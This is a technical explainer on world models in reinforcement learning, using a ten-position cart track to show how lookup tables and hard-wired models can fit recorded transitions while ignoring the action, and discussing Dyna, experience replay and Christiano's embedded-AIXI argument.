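# Lookup-table and hard-wired world models that fit the record but ignore the action

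## Recorded transitions and the action input

A world model is a function or program that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Engineers build world models so that a robot, a driving system or a game-playing program can compare actions before it takes one. Many current world models are neural networks, and training adjusts them until their predictions match the outcomes recorded in a log.

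Agreement with the log is limited evidence for a world model, because a model can reproduce the log without error and still be of little use for judging an action that the agent did not try. A lookup table can do this by storing every logged step and returning it on request, but it has nothing to return for a step outside the log. A hard-wired model can do it by computing what the logged agent would have done and ignoring the supplied action.

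### States, actions and transitions

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with agents choosing a sequence of actions. A *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as a camera image, which shows where a box stands but not how heavy it is. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as sending a motor command or making a move in a game. The environment then moves to a new state. A *transition* is one such step, consisting of the state, the action and the next state. Murphy's textbook-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also includes the reward, a score for how good the step was, but predicting the next state does not require it.

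If each observation contains the whole state, a model can predict from the latest observation alone. Otherwise it needs the history of observations and actions, because earlier ones may contain information that the latest observation doesn't. For example, if a box moved slowly when the robot pushed it, the box is probably heavy.

The *record* is the full set of transitions that engineers fit a model to. The *behaviour policy* is the rule that chose the actions in it. This may be a human operator with a joystick, an older control program, or a mixture of many people and programs. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines such a dataset as one whose actions come from the behaviour policy and whose next states come from the environment's dynamics, given the state and the action. The behaviour policy therefore strongly influences which combinations of state and action appear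 in the record. Those combinations are the record's *coverage*, which some authors call its support.

### A cart on a track

A very small environment is enough to show most of the problem. A cart stands on a track with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. At each step it can move left, stay or move right, and the track stops it at either end. With d(left) = −1, d(stay) = 0 and d(right) = +1, the true rule for the next position is

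T(s, a) = min(9, max(0, s + d(a))).

The minimum and maximum only keep the cart on the track, so moving left from 0 leaves it at 0. The position is the whole state, and the agent observes it directly.

The controller that produced the record steers the cart towards the middle, moving it right when it is at positions 0 to 4 and left when it is at positions 5 to 9. The record contains episodes, or separate runs, starting at every position. A cart that starts at 0 travels up to 5, goes back to 4, and then alternates between 4 and 5 until the episode ends. Nothing is random, so a second visit to a position only adds a copy of a transition already in the record. The table below shows every distinct transition in the record. Each number is the position that followed, and a dash marks a combination of position and action that never occurred.

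| Action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | – | – | – | – | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| stay | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | – | – | – |

Ten positions and three actions make 30 state-action pairs, and the record contains 10 of them. Running the same controller for another million steps would add no new pairs.

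Ten of the 20 dashes are for "stay", an action the controller never took. Each of the other ten is for a position and an action that both appear in the record, but never together. For example, the record contains the cart at 2 and the cart moving left, but not the cart moving left from 2. An action is *untried* in a state if the record contains no instance of it in that state, even if it is common in other states.

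*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for world models, defines this formally. It compares the set of state-action combinations in the training data with a larger set, which contains every combination that can be assembled from components that each occur somewhere in the data. On the track, the larger set has 10 × 2 = 20 members, since only two actions ever occur, and the record contains half of them. The paper calls the other half the combinatorial gap. Moving left from 2 is in the gap. Staying at 2 is outside the larger set because staying never occurs in the record, so an error there would be more excusable.

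The ten pairs are enough to judge the recorded controller, but a controller that always moves left, to park the cart at 0, relies on a different set of ten pairs, only five of which are in the record. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, separates coverage of everything that any policy could reach from coverage for a single policy. The first is hard to achieve in any large environment because the amount of data it takes grows with the number of states. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect the missing data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage in this setting as "inherited, not constructed".

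### Predicting with and without the action

In the simplest case, a world model is a function T(s, a) = s′ that takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state s′. The function's second argument is the *action input*. When transitions are random, the model gives a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state, and the deterministic function is the special case in which one next state has probability 1.

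Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses "world model" more broadly, for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with prediction or decisions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the narrower sense, which is the one that matters for planning. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities whose error stays within a fixed bound, and distinguish it from representations of the state alone. The bound applies to every state and every action, so a world model of the track in this sense has to be right, or nearly right, about all 30 state-action pairs.

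Zhu's broad category includes both action-conditioned and action-unconditioned models. An *action-conditioned* model predicts the next observation from the history and the current action, while an *action-unconditioned* model predicts it from the history alone. The history may include past actions, so a program that receives everything the cart has done up to now, but not the move it is about to make, is still action-unconditioned. Video prediction is the standard example of an action-unconditioned task, since most footage has no labels for what the people or machines in it were trying to do.

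What does a predictor learn if it has no access to the action? Nam and colleagues write it as an average. For a finite set of actions,

Tπ(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. The formula takes what would happen under each action, weights it by how often the policy chose that action, and adds up the results. Zhu makes the same observation in words: action-unconditioned predictors "implicitly average over the actions or behaviors represented in the data", which limits their use for planning and control.

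Suppose a second operator had sometimes driven the cart, so that from position 2 it went right three times in four and left once in four. A predictor of s′ from s alone would then assign probability 3/4 to position 3 and 1/4 to position 1. If it had to give a single number and training penalised squared error, it would predict the average, 2.5, where the cart never stands. An action-conditioned model could do much better on the same data by returning 3 for right and 1 for left, so leaving out the action would visibly increase the prediction error.

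Ignoring the action causes no error on the actual record. The controller takes exactly one action at each position, so the average has a single term, and a predictor that adds 1 to positions 0 to 4 and subtracts 1 from positions 5 to 9 is right every time. It has learned the combined behavior of the track and the controller.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a condition on the data. According to the paper, supplying the action to a model is informative only to the extent that actions vary within a given state. The paper measures this by the variance that remains in the action once the state is known. With several action dimensions, it uses the variance in the direction where it is smallest. If right counts as +1 and left as −1, and each recorded pair counts once, the actions on the track have a variance of 1 overall but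 0 at any particular position. Someone who looked only at the list of actions would find equal numbers of lefts and rights and might think the data varied.

Action-unconditioned models can still be useful. Zhu notes that footage without action labels is far more plentiful than robot logs, and that a model can learn a good deal from it about how objects move and interact. Engineers can then continue training the model on a smaller set of transitions that include actions. The model has to learn the effect of choosing one action over another from this smaller set.

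### Fitting and planning

To *fit* a model is to adjust it until its error on the record is low. For an action-conditioned model the usual procedure, as Zhu gives it, is maximum likelihood: training raises the total log-probability that the model assigns to the next observations in the record, given the histories and actions that preceded them. A model that returns a single prediction typically minimises a regression error instead. For a model T̂ of the track this could be

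E = (1/10) · Σ (T̂(s, a) − s′)²,

with the sum running over the ten recorded transitions. A perfect fit means E = 0. The other 20 pairs do not appear in the sum.

Planning uses the same model to compare possible actions. In Zhu's account of planning at the moment of decision, the program starts from the current state and runs the model forward along each of a set of candidate action sequences. It scores the predicted end states, for example by their distance from a goal. Then it carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new observation, and starts again. Engineers can also use the model as a simulator in which to train a policy. This too requires the model to predict the effects of actions the behaviour policy did not take, because an improving policy will start to take them.

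Suppose the cart is at 2, the goal is 0, and a planner looks two steps ahead, so it compares 3 × 3 = 9 action sequences. The record covers every step of only one of them, moving right twice, which takes the cart to 4. Moving left twice reaches the goal, but that plan relies on the model's predictions for moving left from 2 and from 1, which nobody has checked. Murphy warns more generally that a policy may query a learned model where nobody has collected data, so the predictions are unreliable and the policy learns the wrong thing.

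The difference also shows up in measurements. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained small world models on 164 of 206 demonstrations of Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. One version learned its dynamics from the demonstrations alone. The other also learned from "branches", which Pandya made by starting at every fourth recorded state, adding noise to the next eight demonstrated actions, and running the simulator to see what would follow. Both versions had the same number of training updates, and Pandya repeated the comparison over 15 training runs.

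On demonstrations held out from training, with the demonstrators' own actions as input, the two versions performed almost identically. Their average errors over 15 steps, in normalised units, were 0.011 without branches and 0.012 with them. With random actions as input, the error in predicting the block over ten steps was 0.025 without branches and 0.007 with them. A forecast that ignored the random actions and assumed the agent did nothing had an error of 0.023, so the model trained only on demonstrations was, on average, slightly worse than that forecast.

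The improvement does not come only from trying more actions in the same states, because the branches also lead to new states. On 50 fresh episodes from a scripted expert, the two versions differed even under the recorded actions, with errors of 0.042 and 0.020, so the near-tie seems to depend on test data that closely resemble the training demonstrations. But setting aside part of a record, a very common way to check a model, produces that kind of test data.

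Researchers have long described the planner's question as a "what if" question. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, treats answering such counterfactual queries as the core of the subject. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) separates two meanings of "what if". A world model predicts the consequences of an action in a given state. An individual counterfactual is about how one particular past event would have gone under another action, with the same hidden disturbance, such as the same gust of wind. A planner needs the first, which concerns an *intervention*. This means setting the action from outside, whatever the behaviour policy would have chosen. On the track nothing is hidden or random, so both readings have the same answer.

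By the true rule, a cart that moves left from 2 arrives at 1. A lookup table of the record has no entry for this move, and a model that computes the controller's action internally returns 3. The ten recorded transitions contradict neither model, so finding out which kind one has requires supplying an action that the controller would not have taken. The simplest case, moving left from 2, is enough.

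## A lookup table of observed transitions

A lookup-table model is a store of recorded transitions plus a rule for retrieving them. To build one for the cart on the track, a program goes through the record and, for each transition (s, a, s′), writes s′ in a cell labelled (s, a). For an episode in which the cart starts at 0 and keeps moving right, the program writes 1 in cell (0, right), 2 in cell (1, right), and so on. To make a prediction, it returns the number in the cell for the current position and the supplied action. If that cell is empty, the lookup is a *miss*, and the program needs some other way to handle it.

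In a random environment, one cell may need several next states, so the program can keep a count for each and return the frequencies. Humphrys, in *Building a model of Pxa(y)*, points out that a full table, with a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, would consist almost entirely of zeros. In chess, for example, only a handful of the billions of possible boards can follow one move by each side. A program can save most of that space by storing only the counts above zero.

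On the track, the observed transitions fill 10 of the table's 30 cells. The table has zero error on the record, as it would in any deterministic environment.

### Tables with and without the action

The table just described has the action in its labels, so it does use its action input. But each position on the track has at most one filled cell, so replacing the matching action with another returns no prediction rather than a different one.

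A programmer could also leave the action out and label each cell with the position alone. Like any action-unconditioned predictor of the track, this state-only table can fit the record perfectly, but it is action-blind, returning 3 for position 2 whatever action is supplied. It is wrong about all 20 untried pairs, and because the record fills all ten of its cells, the user sees no empty cell that would reveal the gap.

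A time-step table labels its cells with the episode and the step, so it only plays the recording back. Suppose the cart starts at 2 and someone pushes it left for three steps. The cart moves to 1, then to 0, and stays there. A time-step table returns 3, 4 and 5. A state-only table that receives the cart's true position at each step returns 3, 2 and 1. Both tables are wrong at every step, although the state-only table at least bases each prediction on the cart's current position.

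Programmers who ask a language model to write a world model as code have to guard against a similar problem, because the code can contain a lookup table. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) includes a prompt for a general transition model that avoids hardcoding and covers all the mechanics of the available actions.

### Filling an empty cell

The table below compares several rules for a miss. It gives each rule's prediction for moving left from position 2, where the right answer is 1, and how many of the 20 empty cells the rule gets right.

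| Rule for a miss | Left from 2 | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 12 |
| Copy the result at the nearest position, under any action | 3 | 0 |
| Copy the result at the nearest position with the same action | 4 | 0 |
| Copy the displacement at the nearest position with the same action | 1 | 8 |
| Average the results at the five nearest positions with the same action | 6 | 0 |
| Refuse | none | 0 |

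The no-change rule goes back to Dyna, a design for learning agents that Sutton described in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. In some of his experiments, Dyna treated any action not yet tried in a state as leaving the state unchanged and earning no reward. On the track, this rule does better than any other in the table. It is right about "stay" at all ten positions and about the two moves that run into the end of the track. The eight cells it gets wrong are those in which an untried action would move the cart, and these matter most to a planner looking for a new route.

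Copying from the nearest neighbour requires a measure of distance between state-action pairs. *DeepAveragers* (Shrestha, Lee and colleagues, 2020) treats pairs with different actions as infinitely far apart. The recorded left move nearest to position 2 is the one from 5, which ended at 4, so the model predicts that moving left from 2 takes the cart two places to the right. Another option is to count the difference between left and right as 2, multiply it by a weight w, and add it to the difference in position. The distance from (2, left) is then 2w to (2, right) and 3 to (5, left). With w below 1.5 the prediction is 3, as in the state-only table, and with w above 1.5 it is 4. Whether the action has any influence here therefore depends on w, which cannot be determined from the record.

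Copying the displacement instead of the position gives the right answer. The data are the same, so the improvement comes from the programmer's assumption that a left move shifts the cart by the same amount everywhere. This fails only at the ends, where the model would move the cart to −1 or 10. In an environment where moves had different effects in different places, the assumption could make predictions worse.

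Averaging is useful when outcomes are noisy. Shrestha and colleagues' basic model gives equal probability to the results of the k nearest transitions with the same action. With k = 5, the model predicts that moving left from 2 leads to 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, with an average of 6. Taking more neighbours makes this prediction worse, because every recorded left move happened on the other half of the track. Models of this type can also predict arrival only at states where a recorded transition ended. In the record, the cart starts at 0 but never arrives there, so no plan to park it at 0 could succeed in the model.

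A model can also be built to make no prediction for unfamiliar state-action pairs. *MOReL* (2020), a method for learning from fixed datasets, combines a learned model with a detector for such pairs. It sends them to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and carries a penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction but ends the simulated run with no further reward. This approach would give no predictions, right or wrong, for the 20 cells, so a planner on the track could only repeat the controller's moves.

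As a compromise, Shrestha and colleagues let the model guess but subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant C times the distance to the neighbour. For moving left from 2, the penalty would be 3C. They tested this on CartPole, a task where a cart has to balance a pole, with three datasets of 100,000 transitions each. With one neighbour and no penalty, the resulting policy was extremely poor on all three. With a very large penalty, it was good only on the dataset from a well-trained agent, where copying the recorded actions is sensible. Between these extremes, the choice of C made little difference. This suggests that planning depends a good deal on whether the model distinguishes its guesses from recorded transitions.

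### Dyna and experience replay

Tables worked well in Dyna despite their gaps. A Dyna agent alternates between real steps in its environment and simulated steps in its model, and learns from both. Sutton tested it in a 6-by-9 maze with four possible moves and a reward only at the goal. Without simulated steps, each trip to the goal extended the learned route by about one step. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, the agent was generally following the best route by its fourth trip.

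In the version that Rhodes (2020) sets out for students in *RL*, the program picks a state it has visited and an action it has taken there for each simulated step, so it never looks up an empty cell. A variant called Dyna-Q+ includes untried actions in planning. It fills their cells using the no-change rule and adds a bonus that grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried the action. The bonus leads the agent to try the action, and the real outcome then replaces the guess. When Sutton opened a shortcut in the maze after 3,000 steps, only the agent with the bonus found it. The agent could therefore correct its no-change entries by acting, which is not possible with a fixed record.

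Later systems replaced the table with a neural network. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces MBPO and the Dreamer family back to Dyna. MBPO runs short simulations from real states, and the Dreamer family trains its policy inside the model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the same loop of real and generated experience in all five agents it evaluates.

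Other agents used stored transitions without a model. In *experience replay*, an agent saves its transitions in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, observe that this amounts to using a perfect model that simulates only from states the agent has seen. Murphy makes the same point about a single simulated step in a deterministic table. On Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent with replay outscored an agent with a learned neural model, using less experience and computation. But a buffer covers only the states it contains, and it usually records only one continuation for each.

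*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of when a learned model should do better than replay. An agent has crossed a stream on a fallen tree to reach food. On another occasion it pushed over a decaying tree, with nothing to gain. Now it sees a decaying tree beside a stream, with food on the far side. No stored transition connects pushing this tree with reaching the food, but a model that treats "the tree falls when pushed" and "there is food across the stream" as separate facts could combine them.

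They tested the idea in a maze of 3 by 3 cells. Every agent trained on all transitions from the layouts with one wall, plus a varying amount of data from the test layouts, which had two walls. One agent learned by replay. Two others learned from transitions that a small neural network generated in simulated runs of 1 or 10 steps from recorded states. An agent failed if, in any cell of a test layout, most of its 30 training runs chose a wrong action.

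| Data from the two-wall layouts | Replay | Model, 1 step | Model, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Only those along the path to the goal | failed | succeeded | succeeded |
| Only those from the farthest cell | failed | failed | succeeded |
| None | failed | failed | failed |

In the second row, the missing transitions are untried actions in states that appear in the data, as with the cart at position 2. The network predicted these transitions almost perfectly because the single-wall layouts included examples of an agent walking into a wall and into an open cell. The failures in the last row occurred because the simulated runs had no two-wall state to start from.

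The network needed a regularity that it could carry over from one layout to another. Young and colleagues also tried an open grid in which the input gives each position its own label, so nothing learned at one position applies at the next. As this grid grew, the learned model did worse relative to replay. It could at best memorise the buffer, and it did so imperfectly.

### Too many cells

We can fill an empty cell by trying the action and recording the result. This takes 20 more observations on the track, but it is infeasible for most environments of interest. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels with two possible values each, so there are 2^4096 such images, or about 10^1233. A table needs a cell for each image under every action, so a record of a trillion transitions would fill at most one cell in 10^1221.

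Most of those images are random speckle that no camera would produce, so an agent could reach far fewer states. But the number of reachable states still grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten carts on ten separate tracks have 10^10 joint positions and 3^10 joint actions, which makes about 6 × 10^14 cells. Filling them at a thousand observations a second would take more than 18,000 years, even though each cart follows the same simple rule.

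*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) tests a literal lookup table on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, with screens of 64 by 64 pixels in 16 colours. The program stores each screen it has seen, the actions it has tried there and the results. It then tries an untested action or moves to the nearest screen that has one. In eight-hour runs it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels.

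This depended on shrinking the table first. Some of the games let the player click on any of the 4,096 pixels, so the limit of 96,000 steps per game would cover every click on only 23 screens. The program therefore treats each patch of a single colour as one target. It also ignores the part of the screen that shows the remaining steps. Even so, it got stuck on later levels of two games, where there were too many states to explore.

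When states rarely repeat exactly, a stored-transition model has to search for similar ones. *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (Malato and Hautamäki, 2025) compresses each image into a short list of numbers, finds stored images close to the current one, and uses what followed them as the prediction. The paper compares three versions of this method with PlaNet, a trained neural world model, on a racing game, Minecraft and two Atari games. Over 20 steps, two of the three generally did better than PlaNet.

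Malato and Hautamäki also ran each of the three versions with and without restricting the search to transitions that had the supplied action. The restriction did not improve any of them by their measure of distance from the true encoded state, and they recommend leaving it out. They explain that it leaves fewer transitions to choose from, so the closest match is often less similar. Leaving it out is reasonable for predicting how a recording continues, but it produces a state-only table, which would give a planner the same prediction if it supplied a different steering action. The test used the actions from held-out recordings, and in a racing game most of what the driver will do next can probably be predicted from the view of the road.

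Varying the actions does not remove the problem if the agent keeps visiting the same states. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 transitions from a simulated software project in which a program chose actions at random. A nearest-neighbour table of these transitions exactly reproduced all eight test runs that resembled the training data, but it was right on 30% of test cases chosen to exercise every branch of the rules. In a related comparison with 1,000 transitions, it scored 17%, and 0% when the researchers made the quantities ten times larger. Collecting more data in the same way would have helped little, because the random program kept producing nearly the same distinct transitions.

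### Complete tables

A table can be a good world model, and the fault in the track's table is that 20 of its 30 entries are missing. If all 30 were filled in correctly, the table would return the same number as the true rule for every input, so no test of its predictions could tell the two apart, and a planner could use it equally well. van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent learn a table for a small grid of four rooms and search ahead in it before each move, and searching further ahead improved the agent's behaviour. The replay agent of Young and colleagues also succeeded once it had every transition.

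The tabular form does explain why they are missing, though. The entry in one cell gives no information about any other, so each has to be observed separately. Young and colleagues prove a related result for deterministic environments with a known reward. A learner can keep every transition function that fits the record and work out the best behaviour under each, or it can skip the model and keep every set of action values consistent with the recorded transitions. Using a model never leaves more possibilities open than skipping it, and sometimes leaves fewer. But if the learner allows every possible way of filling a table, the two methods leave the same possibilities. The table then adds nothing to the raw transitions without more observations or an assumption that connects the cells.

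More observations would not fix the state-only table. However many different results it stored for position 2, it would still return the same prediction for left and right.

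## A model that works out the action for itself

A hard-wired model works out an action for every state by simulating whatever chose the actions in the record. In the cart example, the controller reads the cart's position at each step and writes a command (left, stay or right) to a *register*, a small memory cell in the cart's electronics. The motor reads the register and moves the cart.

Suppose a programmer who knows all this writes a world model that simulates every part. Given a position s and an action a, the program does the following:

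1. It places a simulated cart at s.
2. It runs a simulated controller, which produces the command c(s): right at positions 0 to 4, left at positions 5 to 9.
3. It writes c(s) to a simulated register.
4. It drives a simulated motor from that register and returns the cart's new position.

If T is the true rule for the track, the model is

H(s, a) = T(s, c(s)).

The model takes the action a as an input, but the right-hand side of the equation doesn't use it. If the action supplied at position 2 is "left", the simulated controller still writes "right" and the model still returns 3. The model fits all ten recorded transitions because the supplied action equals c(s) in each of them. It is wrong about the other 20 state-action pairs, and it makes the same prediction as the state-only table for every input.

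The state-only table has no description of a motor, while this model contains all of T, including both ends of the track and the "stay" command that the controller never uses. A programmer could repair it by changing step 3 to write a to the register instead of c(s). But a hard-wired model doesn't have to keep its parts separate. The rule "add 1 below position 5, otherwise subtract 1" makes the same predictions and has no register where a could be written.

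If someone lifts the cart from 2 and puts it down at 0, the model correctly predicts that the cart will go to 1 next, because the controller is still running. Its predictions are wrong only when something overrides the controller.

### AIXI and short programs

A learner that aims for a complete physical model could end up with one that ignores its action input. A robot's computer is a physical object, so a good enough simulation of the robot and its surroundings also computes the commands that the computer sends to the motors and does not need them as input. Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post on LessWrong, argued that an idealised learning agent would come to model itself in this way.

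The agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a theoretical standard for reinforcement learning. At each step AIXI sends out an action and receives a *percept* (an observation and a reward). It is not told which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing the percepts. Each program reads the actions so far and outputs percepts. A program of length ℓ bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ). AIXI discards programs that contradict the percepts and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the programs that remain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this weighted mixture as the "world model" that AIXI uses for planning.

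Unlike a bare table, AIXI assumes that short programs are more likely to be right. This assumption connects one case to another, so AIXI can generalise from very little data. No computer can run AIXI, because it would need unlimited time. Christiano's argument is about approximations to AIXI that run on physical machines.

### Three models of the same wires

Christiano imagines such an approximation, A, inside an indestructible box. An input wire, W1, brings in percepts, and an output wire, W2, carries A's outputs to the world. W2 therefore has the same function as the cart's register. In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares describes a similar arrangement, in which the output register of a bounded version of AIXI is connected to its motor channel, and calls this the obvious way to put the agent into its environment.

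For simplicity, Christiano supposes that the universe's laws and starting conditions have a short description, which A can infer. Two programs then predict A's percepts perfectly.

- In Model 1, A's outputs set the values on W2. Everything else follows physical law, and A receives the values on W1.
- In Model 2, the program ignores A's outputs. Everything follows physical law, including the computer that runs A, and A receives the values on W1.

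Model 2 simulates the computer to work out what the computer will send, and so predicts the right signal on W2. Both models predict an intact output wire and the same signals, so A could not tell them apart by checking the wire, contrary to one reader's objection in the comments on *AIXI and Existential Despair*. They differ only about what would happen if A sent something other than what it does send, just as the true rule and the hard-wired model differ about moving left from 2.

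Model 1 is longer because it needs an exception to physics. Physical law already determines the voltage on W2, so the program must specify which wire to override, at what times, and with which values. Christiano estimated that this takes about 10,000 bits and called that figure optimistic. A difference of that size would give Model 2 about 2^10000 (roughly 10^3010) times the weight of Model 1.

One might expect A to become indifferent to everything it does, but Model 2 has no influence on A's choices. Write w₁ and w₂ for the weights of the two models, and V₁(y) and V₂(y) for the reward that each predicts if A outputs y. When A compares y with an alternative y′, the difference in expected reward is

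w₁ · [V₁(y) − V₁(y′)] + w₂ · [V₂(y) − V₂(y′)].

The second bracket is zero because Model 2 predicts the same reward whatever A outputs. The comparison then depends entirely on Model 1, however small w₁ is, so A should behave sensibly.

But there are other models. Like Model 2, Christiano's Model 3 ignores A's outputs, except that a large reward follows if A ever outputs the sequence 0011011000111010100. Even if the exception took 500 bits to write on top of the 19-bit sequence, Model 3 would be more than 9,000 bits shorter than Model 1 and so have vastly more weight. It also affects the comparison, because its predictions depend on A's outputs. A would therefore try the sequence and, when no reward came, move on to a Model 4 with a different sequence. Christiano says that A would not literally do this, since many other strange models would also influence it, but he expects behaviour that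 is just as arbitrary.

The track's equivalent of Model 3 is the hard-wired model plus a rule that the commands "stay, stay, left" make the cart jump to 0. The record contains no "stay", so the rule cannot conflict with it, and a planner with the goal of getting the cart to 0 would choose those commands.

### The cost of connecting the action

Wyeth (2025), in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, replies that AIXI does not work like this, because Hutter's definition gives every program the actions as a free extra input and only requires it to account for the percepts. Suppose A sees its own arm move left whenever it outputs "left". A program that reads the action from its input predicts this perfectly, and Wyeth argues that such a program is always simpler than one that derives the movement from the physics of A's computer. A reader of Christiano's post made a similar point with a repeater,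 a device that sends A's output back as its next input. If the outputs are complicated, a program that copies the action is much shorter than one that reproduces the same signals without reading the action.

Christiano's answer to the repeater was that a simulation of the universe already includes A, so A's outputs appear on W2 without any addition to the program. Free actions do not remove this difficulty, because the input supplies only the action's value, and the program still has to specify where in the simulated universe that value goes.

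The disagreement is therefore about what the shortest program contains. If it simulates a universe that includes A, reading the action from the input makes it longer. If it describes only a room and a robot arm, it doesn't include A's reasoning, and adding that would probably take far more bits than reading the action. Most world models that engineers build are closer to the second case, since they cover a camera view or a game screen but not the operator's mind. But adding a simple controller, such as the one on the track, takes very few bits.

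The figure of 10,000 bits also overestimates the difference between the models. Another reader pointed out that Model 2 has to locate a wire too, because it reads A's percepts off W1. Model 1 needs extra bits only for W2, which is easier to locate once the program has found W1. The respondent in the thread accepted that this took substantially fewer bits, but held that the number was still large enough for the argument.

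### Whether the odd models cancel

Several readers objected that strange models should have no overall effect. For every model in which some sequence brings a reward, another has the same sequence bring an equal loss. If both models have the same length, they have the same weight, and their effects on A's choice cancel. Wyeth also expects cancellation, and treats it as the natural assumption about an agent that assigns some probability to its actions having no effect.

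For Model 2 the cancellation is exact, as the equation above shows. For models like Model 3 it requires pairs of programs to have exactly equal weights, and a one-bit difference in length makes one program's weight double the other's. If the odd models together had 2^9000 times the weight of Model 1, their effects would have to cancel to within about one part in 2^9000 for Model 1 to determine the choice of action. Christiano considers such a cancellation outlandishly unlikely, and compares it to replies to Pascal's Wager in which the promises and threats of all possible gods balance out.

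But if Model 1 is about as short as Model 2, rough cancellation is enough, so the argument depends mostly on the difference in length.

One reader proposed restricting the mixture to programs that respond to their input, which would exclude Model 2. This doesn't solve the problem, because Model 3 responds to one input sequence and so would pass a test of whether a program ever uses the action.

### Simulating the agent inside the model

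Model 2 requires a program that computes what A will do, and no such program exists for the ideal AIXI. AIXI's mixture contains only environments whose probabilities a computer can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states formally that an environment containing an AIXI agent lies outside the set of environments AIXI considers. Strictly speaking, AIXI could therefore never settle on Model 2 as a description of itself.

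Christiano's A is an approximation that runs on a real computer, so this objection does not apply to it directly, but a related one does. To compute Model 2's predictions, A has to simulate a computer running A, and that simulated A has to compute the same predictions, and so on without end. Christiano replied that people cannot simulate themselves either, yet they can believe that their behaviour results from physical law and use this belief to make predictions.

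The regress arises only when the learner is also the agent in the model. It doesn't arise for the track, because the programmer who writes the model is not the controller. Likewise, a neural network trained on the logs of a simpler control program could in principle represent that whole program.

Christiano also raised an objection to his own argument. A can easily check Model 1 against W2 by comparing the signal on the wire with what it just sent. It has time to run Model 2 for only a few of these signals, so for the rest it has to estimate the chance that Model 2 would have been right. If it treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, Model 2 loses one bit of its advantage each time, and after 10,000 unchecked bits the advantage is gone. An agent could therefore come to act sensibly because it failed to notice that its own outputs result from physics.

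Christiano gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, a reasonable method of inference would give some fixed probability to Model 2 being right throughout, and would not lower it for every calculation that A has no time to do. Second, the part of A that makes inferences might have access to the fact that a program produces A's outputs. Third, A might observe its own hardware. If it can see an event that leads to the signal on W2, it can predict the signal from that event, and the action adds almost nothing to the prediction.

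The last reason also applies to the cart. Suppose each recorded state includes the contents of the register just before the motor reads it. A model can then predict every move from the register and ignore the action input, even if the controller chose its commands at random. The log would contain left, stay and right at every position, but only one action for each combination of position and register contents.

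### Predicting actions and percepts together

In Hutter's definition of AIXI, the programs that model the world receive the agent's actions as input. A more direct way to build an agent that regards itself as part of the world is to treat its actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its programs have to produce the actions as well as the percepts.

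- Under the *chronological* universal prior, which AIXI uses, a program reads the actions a₁, a₂, … and outputs the percepts e₁, e₂, …. It must output each percept before it reads any later action.
- Under the *joint* universal prior, a program reads nothing and outputs the whole sequence a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂, ….

In both cases the weight of a program falls by half with each extra bit. To predict a percept, joint AIXI takes the joint probability ξ of the history h, the action and the percept, and divides it by the probability of the history and the action:

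ξ(e | h, a) = ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h, a).

This gives an advantage to programs that predicted the agent's actions. For example, two hypotheses about the track might both include the true rule for how the cart moves, but the first treats every command as equally likely and the second simulates the controller. Under the chronological prior, they explain the ten recorded transitions equally well, and simulating the controller only makes the second program longer. Under the joint prior, the first gives the ten commands a probability of (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049, while the second gives them a probability of 1. Each step adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the second hypothesis's advantage, so after a thousand steps it could be more than 1,500 bits longer and still have the greater weight. A joint learner therefore strongly favors including the controller in its model, as Christiano assumes in his argument.

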